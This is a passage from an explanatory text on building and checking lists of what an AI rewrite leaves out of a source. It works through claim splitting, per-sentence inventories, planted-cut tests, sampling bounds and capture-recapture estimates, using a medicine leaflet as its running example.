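Small claims expose partial losses better, but it is hard to say how small they should be. Metropolitansky and Larson don't require atomic claims, because splitting has no clear endpoint. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, but it can also be split further into claims such as "California exists".

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split one sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and films into 15 claims by hand. Five methods that prompt a language model each split it into five to eight. One of the handwritten claims is "Alfred Hitchcock's death occurred on the 29th day of a month", which would be useless as its own entry.

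The leaflet's nausea sentence could also become three claims: the trial had 412 patients, 31 of them reported nausea, and the nausea usually came in the first two days. The list would then have seven entries instead of five. If a program missed only the three nausea claims, its recall would fall from 4/5 (80%) to 4/7 (57%). If it missed only the warfarin exception, its recall would rise from 80% to 6/7 (86%), although it had missed the more dangerous cut. FActScore has the same weakness because it gives every fact equal weight.

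Wanner and colleagues measured how the splitting method affected FActScore on 6,000 biographies by 12 language models. The average biography yielded between 20.2 and 43.5 claims, depending on the method, and the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which produced nonsense such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without that method, the range was only 33.0% to 35.3%, and the methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both scored 33.0%. Scores for individual models varied more with the remaining methods. GPT-4's biographies, for example, scored between 51.1% and 56.1%.

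Using smaller claims had little effect on the average share that Wikipedia supported, but it more than doubled the number of claims. The number matters more for an omission list, because someone has to read the entries.

More claims don't necessarily cover the source better. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan et al., 2024) tested four models on splitting 2,168 clinical notes into facts. Some models wrote 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others, yet smaller open models often left out key details or invented some.

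Examples seem to control the size of claims better than instructions do. Wanner and colleagues found that two prompts with different instructions but the same worked examples produced similar claims, while examples split more finely produced many more claims. A developer who wants entries of a certain size should therefore show the model a few examples of that size instead of just asking for "atomic" claims.

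### Agreement on a fixed list

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, accept that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. They still achieved good agreement by writing the claims themselves and having crowd workers check them. They used human-written summaries to write *atomic content units*, each with one fact and the minimum context it needed. The crowd workers then decided whether an AI summary contained each unit.

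Krippendorff's alpha for those decisions was 0.75, compared with averages of 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections. InfoLossQA's annotators reached 0.50 on whole sentences, though they had the harder task of finding the losses themselves.

The 0.75 figure doesn't include disagreement about how to write the units. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people might write different units, but argue that this doesn't favour any summary because all are judged against the same set. Two people given the leaflet's nine claims would probably agree on all but the daily limit. If they split the leaflet into claims themselves, they might not even produce the same number. Anyone comparing two omission lists should therefore settle on one set of claims first.

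### Context that small entries need

Splitting can also change the meaning of the source. Liu and colleagues begin with a unit for the main clause, then add units for the other facts. If the leaflet were split this way, the main-clause unit could omit the warfarin exception. A crude split at "unless" could produce "Your doctor has agreed", which is untrue for many patients.

*CREDENCE* (2026) uses grammatical rules to find claims that need further splitting. One signal is an adverbial clause, such as one that begins with "unless". But the splitter still has to write claims that are faithful to the source.

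Sometimes the missing context is in a different sentence. "The limit is four tablets in 24 hours" is correct only for 200 mg tablets. A patient with 400 mg tablets who followed that entry could take 1,600 mg a day, twice what the leaflet allows. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) calls claims like this "too atomic" and proposes *molecular facts*, which contain only as much detail as they need to keep their meaning when they stand alone. Here, that would be "The limit is four 200 mg tablets in 24 hours."

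A test of adding context to claims used 726 examples from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. With bare claims, a checking program reached the right verdict from the right person's page 68.7% of the time. With added context, it did so 73.4% to 76.2% of the time, depending on the method. The average claim grew from about eight words to between 10 and 16.

Extra context can also mislead the reader. Suppose the rewrite had kept the four-tablet limit but dropped the strength. A checker would mark "four 200 mg tablets in 24 hours" as missing, and the reader might think the limit was gone. In another experiment, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that 1.7% to 9.6% of claims with added context had this kind of problem, again depending on the method.

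Replacing pronouns is a safer kind of addition. *DnDScore* (2024) compared verdicts on claims with and without added context. The context rarely turned a supported claim into an unsupported one. Nearly half of the claims that became supported had a pronoun replaced by what it referred to. A bare "it" in a list of source claims could therefore cause false alarms, because the checker may not recognize content that the rewrite contains.

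Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim needs more context by adding all the relevant context, fact-checking both versions and seeing whether the verdict changes. It changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the program that extracted them and the search engine that supplied the evidence. For an omission list, the equivalent test is whether the added context would change what the reader does. The tablet strength could change how much medicine a patient takes, so it belongs in the entry for the daily limit.

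The program Claimify puts square brackets around context it has inferred. The entry could then be "The limit is four [200 mg] tablets in 24 hours", so that readers know "200 mg" comes from elsewhere in the source.

Checking claims separately can miss a lost connection between them, even when each claim is clear. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that mixes up different people named Dick Hanley but gets a FActScore of 100%, because Wikipedia supports each fact separately. Suppose a longer leaflet gave an interval of six hours for adults and eight for children, and the rewrite swapped the intervals. Separate checks for "adults", "children", "six hours" and "eight hours" would all succeed. Each claim has to include both a group of patients and its interval.

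### How well splitting works now

Recent checks suggest that language models split ordinary prose well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers reviewed 410 claims that a model had extracted from AI-written answers and found one factual error and 13 claims that needed more context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, had faults in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, and correcting them by hand barely changed the scores, but five slightly altered the meaning.

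Programs built for fact-checking may also ignore instructions, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Factcheck-GPT, which Metropolitansky and Larson tested, classifies commands as "non-claims", and their own program leaves out recommendations. The daily limit, the warfarin rule and the storage temperature are all instructions, so a fact-checking program could discard three of the leaflet's five sentences before the comparison began. The prompt for an omission list should ask for instructions as well as facts.

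Splitting also costs more and doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it made checking two to four times as expensive, hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, and had mixed results for specialized checkers. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model towards side issues. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier work in which the benefit varied with the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

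The goal in these studies was a single verdict on a whole claim, while an omission list has to identify the missing part. Splitting sentences into facts is therefore worth the effort on a leaflet. On a hospital record of 580 sentences, it could take much more work, since 4.4 facts per sentence would mean about 2,550 checks. Splitting only sentences with numbers, conditions or exceptions can reduce the work, although all five sentences in the leaflet would still need splitting.

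### Small claims for checking, larger groups for reading

The list a person reads can differ from the list a program checks. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a layered display for checking a summary against its sources. The user first sees a card for each summary sentence, with a background colour showing how well the sources support it. Opening a card reveals the sentence's atomic claims, and selecting a claim leads to the evidence. An omission list could use similar layers to show what was cut, going from topics to missing claims to source passages.

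Some evidence suggests that readers want this kind of structure. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), participants made 28 suggestions for improving AI summaries of search results. The most common request, with eight mentions, was for a format easier to scan, such as bullet points or thematic groups. Several participants also wanted shorter summaries. These are stated preferences about summaries, so they don't show how many omissions a person will read or whether grouping them helps anyone notice an important one.

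The evidence for links to the source is stronger because it comes from a test of performance. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked phrases in an AI summary to passages in the source. Readers answered questions about the two texts faster and more accurately with the links, particularly when the summary contained invented details. The study used only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question, and it didn't test lists of omissions. Still, a reader who doubts an entry also needs to find the original words quickly.

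A sensible procedure is to choose the size separately for each stage:

1. Name the reader and the decision at stake. For example, a patient on warfarin has to decide whether to take both medicines and how many tablets to take.
2. Split the source into claims small enough to separate a rule from its exception and a number from its topic. Record the source passage for each claim.
3. Check every claim against the whole rewrite.
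4. Group the missing claims by topic, add any context the reader needs, and put the topics that affect the decision first.
5. Link every displayed entry to its source passage, including any passage that supplied added context.

For the patient on warfarin, the leaflet's five missing claims would become four entries.

| Topic | Entry | Source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Use with other medicines | A doctor can agree to use with warfarin. | 3 |
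| Dose | The limit is four [200 mg] tablets in 24 hours. | 2, with the strength from 1 |
| Side effects | In a trial, 31 of 412 patients reported nausea, usually in the first two days. | 4 |
| Storage | Store below 25 °C. | 5 |

The topic headings make the list easy to scan, and the entries beside them still contain the lost details. In a longer list, the software could show the first few entries in full and collapse the rest under their headings. It shouldn't collapse the warfarin entry for this patient, because the heading "Use with other medicines" doesn't mention the lost exception. For a pharmacist who stocks the tablets, the software could list the same checked claims with storage first, without comparing the two texts again.

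## How to check the list itself

Like the rewrite, an omission list is a selective account of the source, so it can leave out some of the cuts. The four-entry list for the patient on warfarin would look just as complete without the entry on warfarin.

### The regress

If the first omission list may have missed some cuts, someone can ask for a second list of only those cuts. But the second list can be incomplete too, and so can any list after it. Even an empty list can't show that nothing remains, because a checker returns one both when every cut has already been listed and when it has overlooked the last one.

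The flawed list in the first section included the daily limit, the nausea figures, the storage temperature and a false alarm about adults. A second pass might add the tablet strength. A third might add nothing, even though the warfarin exception is still missing.

Extra passes help, up to a point. In one test in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models received 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had to list every word that fit. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, found 54% of the matching words in one attempt. Pooling its answers raised this to 71% after four attempts and 84% after 16. When asked about each word separately, it recognized about 98% of the matching words.

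The separate questions work because the candidates form a fixed set. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) explains that nothing in an AI-written legal filing points to a precedent it lacks, so a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the research. Williams contrasts this with software that searches a fixed collection for relevant documents, where the total is known and people can measure recall. An omission list resembles the document search because the leaflet has five sentences and every cut comes from one of them. A check that covers the whole source can therefore end the regress.

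### A list that restores the source

Engineers who compress sound and images can guarantee that no data is missing. A *lossy* coder stores an approximation of the original, and a second file, the *residual*, stores the difference. If the coder rounds 412 to 400, the residual is 12, and adding the two restores 412. To find any gaps in the residual, a program adds it to the approximation and checks whether the sum matches the original.

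The approximation and the residual together contain everything in the original, so on average they need at least as much space as the best exact compression of the original alone.

A word-by-word edit record is a residual for text. To recover the leaflet's source from the rewrite, the record would need to list the 36 source words missing from the rewrite, their positions, and the six rewrite words to remove. With the 20-word rewrite and the 36 missing words, the patient would have 56 words and a set of positions instead of the 50-word source.

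An omission list can restore the source with little extra text only if the AI system deletes text without rewording it. If the system had dropped sentences 2 and 5 of the leaflet and left the others alone, a list of those two sentences with their numbers would be enough to restore the leaflet exactly. The rewrite and the list together would be no longer than the leaflet, apart from the numbers.

When text has been reworded, a readable list can at best restore its content. The entry "Each tablet contains 200 mg" gives the patient the fact but not the original sentence, so a program can't check the restored text by comparing strings. Testing readers' comprehension could help, but whoever writes the questions may not think of the warfarin exception either. It is more practical for software to store the source and the exact edit record for checking, and to show the reader a shorter list.

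### What a reviewer can certify

Many people would ask a second model to review the list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested this kind of review on 240 answer keys, each listing the English words that can have a given meaning according to the WordNet dictionary. The researchers showed models three versions of each key: one correct, one with two wrong words added, and one with two right words removed. The models had to name any words that should be removed or added.

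| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Planted omissions caught | Unsupported additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model recovered more omissions, but it also proposed over five unsupported words for every key that needed no additions. Some of these words may be real synonyms, since WordNet is incomplete. This test was also harder than checking an omission list, because the reviewers had no source text to search.

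In the paper's other review test, mentioned earlier alongside AbsenceBench, GPT-5.1 had all the candidate words and an exact rule, which avoided both problems. It caught 64% of the planted omissions but also proposed additions to 54% of the complete keys, and this difference of about nine points could be chance. For planted wrong words, the corresponding figures were 94% and 64%, a clear difference of 30 points.

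The paper also gives a formal reason for the asymmetry. Suppose a reviewer has a perfect judge that can tell whether any named candidate belongs on the list. The argument makes three further assumptions:

- The reviewer can ask only about candidates that they can name.
- They can ask fewer questions than there are candidates outside the draft list.
- They have no independent evidence of the list's correct length or of the categories it should cover.

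The reviewer can expose every wrong entry by asking the judge about each one. But at least one candidate outside the list remains unchecked. The judge's answers would be the same whether or not that candidate belonged on the list, so the reviewer can't certify that the list is complete. This holds for people as well as models. A reviewer can still notice an omission, but a partial search can't prove there are none.

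The candidates are the leaflet's nine claims, four of which are on the flawed list. Asking about each of those four exposes the false alarm about adults. If the reviewer then asks about only four of the remaining five, the one left out could be the warfarin exception. Asking about all five violates the second assumption and shows whether the list missed a cut. This is possible because a source text contains a finite number of claims. It would be impossible with an unlimited set of candidates, such as every legal precedent that might apply.

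A review that only removes wrong entries can make matters worse, because the list looks more trustworthy but is no more complete. Without the false alarm, the flawed list has a precision of 100%, but its recall is still 60%. Data from a school-testing service that reviewed its AI-written answer keys before use offer weak evidence of this. An automated grader later attributed 316 errors to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the grader confirmed just 25% of its failing verdicts on such questions when it ran again.

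Several conditions narrow the gap between how well models judge single items and how well they list them all. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 listed the words that fit a simple rule almost as well as it judged them one by one. Small models also did nearly perfectly when they could write the rule as a short program and have a computer run it. Both remedies need a rule that a machine can follow. No such rule was available when models wrote software tests, and there reasoning narrowed the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

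"Report every number in the source that the rewrite lacks" is a suitable rule for an omission list, unlike "Report every loss that matters to the patient". A program could apply the first rule to the leaflet's 200 mg and 25 °C. The researchers didn't test whether reviewers do better with the correct number of answers, a checklist of categories or help from independent reviewers.

### Numbering every source sentence

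If the model has to give a status for every source sentence, a program can check whether any were skipped. The program first numbers the sentences. The model then marks each number as kept, partly kept or cut, and lists what is lost.

| Number | Source sentence | Status | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Adults may take one 200 mg tablet every six hours." | Partly kept | The tablet strength |
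| 2 | "Do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours." | Cut | The daily limit |
| 3 | "Do not take it with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed." | Partly kept | The exception |
| 4 | "In a trial of 412 patients, 31 reported nausea, usually in the first two days." | Partly kept | The figures and the two-day period |
| 5 | "Store below 25 °C." | Cut | The storage temperature |

The program checks that each number from 1 to 5 appears once with a valid status. If the model skips sentence 3, the program detects the gap without any knowledge of warfarin and prompts the model again. This check catches every missing sentence, so the remaining errors are in the statuses and the descriptions of what is lost.

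The word tests support this format. The table gives F1 scores for three ways of producing the same list.

| Model | List the words that fit | Label all 15 words in one reply | One question per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 |

The largest model did as well labelling everything in one reply as it did answering separate questions, so an inventory may not need a separate request for every sentence. But 580 sentences are much harder to track than fifteen words, so a long record should be processed in batches. In a related test where models had to mark every word true or false in a fixed format, about 12% of the 7B model's replies were unusable.

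If the model wrongly marks sentence 3 as "kept", the patient still won't learn about the exception. But the mistake is now written next to the sentence that disproves it, so a reviewer can challenge it without having to think of the exception first.

Asking the model to cite evidence for each status helps less than one might expect. In a test described in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers took a table of facts about published studies and swapped entries between columns and between rows, leaving wrong data in 40 cells. A model asked to check the table approved all 40 and cited page numbers in support. For the leaflet, a program can confirm that "Do not take it with warfarin" appears in the rewrite, but that doesn't make "kept" the right status. A person should therefore check the "kept" sentences that contain numbers, conditions or exceptions.

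The regress can also reappear inside a sentence. For sentence 4, a model might report that the figures were cut but miss that the two-day period was cut too. Splitting the sentence into claims reduces this risk, as long as the splitter doesn't drop a claim itself. If the splitter records which source words each claim came from, a program can highlight words that belong to no claim. For example, if the splitter dropped the exception, the program would highlight "unless your doctor has agreed".

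The inventory can cover only the text the program receives, so a footnote lost in file conversion won't appear in it. It is also longer than the source, so most readers should see only the entries drawn from it.

### Planting known cuts

An inventory shows that every sentence has a status, but not how often the statuses are right. One way to measure this is to make cuts on purpose, so that the tester already knows the right answer. For the leaflet, a tester could start with a rewrite that says "Do not take it with warfarin unless your doctor agrees", delete the last four words, and see whether the system reports the loss.

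If the system finds 16 of 20 planted cuts, its estimated recall is 80%. With so few cuts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Finding 160 of 200 narrows the interval to about 74–85%.

The recall estimate also gives a rough idea of how many cuts are missing from an ordinary list. If a system with 80% recall lists 12 cuts and a person confirms that all are real, the total is probably about 12/0.8 = 15, so about three are missing. This works only if the planted cuts are as hard to find as the real ones. A system might find every deleted sentence but miss most lost exceptions, so a tester should plant both kinds, along with details blurred into vaguer wording, and report recall for each kind separately. The tester also has to check that each removed fact doesn't survive elsewhere in the rewrite, a problem Fox and colleagues met when they built their clinical test notes.

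Some of the test documents should have no planted cuts, so that false reports can be counted. GPT-5.1's 64% detection rate looked respectable on its own, but the model also often proposed additions to keys that were already complete.

The system also shouldn't receive the number of planted cuts. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short passages with three to seven language errors each. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two. On the same passages, the totals that the four GPT and Claude models reported differed by 3.3 to 3.7 errors between the two prompts.

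On 83 passages, stating the true number raised the average score for the totals by 0.22, but the score for the actual corrections by only 0.04. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found a single real error when it was given no number. When told there were six, it repeated that error and invented five more. A tester should therefore match each reported cut to a planted one instead of comparing totals. The result also suggests that telling a model how many entries are missing from a list may produce the right number of entries without the right content.

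Planting cuts is a good routine test because a developer can repeat it whenever the model or prompt changes. The altered rewrites must not reach patients.

### Sampling unlisted sentences

Planted cuts show how well a system works in general, but a hospital may want to check the list for one long record. A reviewer can draw a random sample of the source sentences that are not on the list and compare each with the rewrite.

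Suppose the reviewer checks 100 sentences and finds no missed cut. If the share of missed cuts among the unlisted sentences is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 2.95%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3%. For samples larger than about 30, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound. If the reviewer checks 300 sentences and finds no missed cut, the bound falls to 1%.

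A low rate among unlisted sentences is not the same as high recall. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an exact relation for a similar problem, where reviewers check some of a model's answers and release the rest. In the terms of an omission list, it is

rate of missed cuts among unlisted sentences = share of all sentences with a cut × (1 − recall) / (1 − share of sentences listed)

If a record of 1,000 sentences has 40 important cuts and a list correctly reports 20 of them, its recall is only 50%. The other 20 cuts are spread among 980 unlisted sentences, a rate of about 2%, so the list would pass the test of 100 sentences about one time in nine. Even then, the 3% bound would allow for about 29 missed cuts among the unlisted sentences, so recall could be as low as 20/49, or 41%. When important cuts are rare, a useful check needs a much larger sample, or one concentrated on sentences with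 doses, conditions and exceptions. In the second case, the bound applies only to those sentences.

The reviewer can also make mistakes. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with inspectors who overlook some defects. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the missed cuts they see, a clean sample of 100 supports a bound of about 6%, not 3%.

One missed cut in the sample raises the 3% bound to about 4.7%. Adding that cut to the list doesn't restore the 3% bound. The reviewer should look for the cause, correct similar sentences and draw a new sample. The leaflet has only five sentences, so checking them all is easier than sampling.

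### Comparing two independent lists

Two lists of the same cuts can give an estimate of how many are on neither. Ecologists and epidemiologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals or cases that no one can count directly. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the basic formula for two sources:

N = (entries on list A × entries on list B) / entries on both

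Suppose list A has 30 real cuts, list B has 24, and 18 are on both. List B includes 18 of A's 30 cuts, or 60%. If the lists are independent, B should also include 60% of all the cuts. Its 24 cuts are then 60% of the total, so the total is 40. Together the lists have 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different cuts, so an estimated four are on neither.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* directly calculates the number of cases that both sources missed. It multiplies the number found only by the first source by the number found only by the second, then divides by the number found by both. Here that again gives 12 × 6 / 18 = 4.

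The French study names four conditions for a valid estimate. Two are that the population is closed, which is true of a finished source and rewrite, and that the entries are matched correctly. Matching is harder, because "the 200 mg strength" and "how much medicine is in each tablet" can describe the same cut. If a program failed to match two of the 18 shared entries, the estimate would rise from 40 to 45. False alarms would also distort the estimate, so a person should remove them first.

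The other two conditions are that every cut is equally easy to find and that the lists are independent. Both are doubtful for language models. Suppose the text has 60 cuts, and 20 of them are lost exceptions that neither model notices. The models find the other 40 independently, at rates of 75% and 60%. They would then produce lists of 30 and 24 with 18 in common, as before. The estimate would still be 40, and you couldn't tell from the three numbers that both models had missed 20 cuts.

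A less extreme overlap has the same effect. If a cut that one model finds is more likely to be on the other's list, the two lists share more cuts and the estimate goes down. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same bias in disease records, where doctors who code a case in one database often report it to another.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between more accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base design. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared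 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. None of these studies tested omission lists, so the size of the bias there is unknown, but an estimate of four missing cuts probably means at least four.

The bias can also go the other way. If one model looks mainly for lost numbers and the other for lost conditions, their lists will share few entries and the estimate will be too high. A third list can help detect dependence between the first two, and the French review of disease records recommends at least three sources. But a third list can't reveal the kinds of cuts that all three miss. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* repeats a warning from earlier work that neither independence nor an equal chance of being found can be tested directly.

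Two lists made by different methods are therefore better than two from similar chatbots. A person could make one list and a model the other, or one could come from a program that searches for numbers and words like "unless".

A second list is useful even when the estimate isn't, because a person can pool the entries and check each one against the rewrite, including a cut that only one model found. Omission lists don't need a majority vote, which can reject a right answer that only a few models gave. In the study of Colombian law, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

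### What people still have to decide

All of these checks depend on someone's judgment of whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. A reviewer who accepts "at first" as a fair version of "usually in the first two days" won't count a missed cut when that detail turns up in a sample. But a patient who still feels sick on the fifth day might think "at first" covers it, when the original wording would have suggested that something was unusual. The 3% bound applies to cuts as the reviewer defines them, and a stricter reviewer could get a different result from the same 100 sentences.

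Counting also treats every cut alike, so people must decide which losses matter. If the text is for a patient, a pharmacist or doctor can say which cuts could lead to harm. They should write down their criteria before they see the list, because a list that looks complete may influence what they consider important.

Reviewers don't have to settle every doubtful case. If two of them disagree about whether the six-hour interval conveys the daily limit, the software can show the source sentence and the rewritten one side by side, so the patient can read the limit in its original wording.
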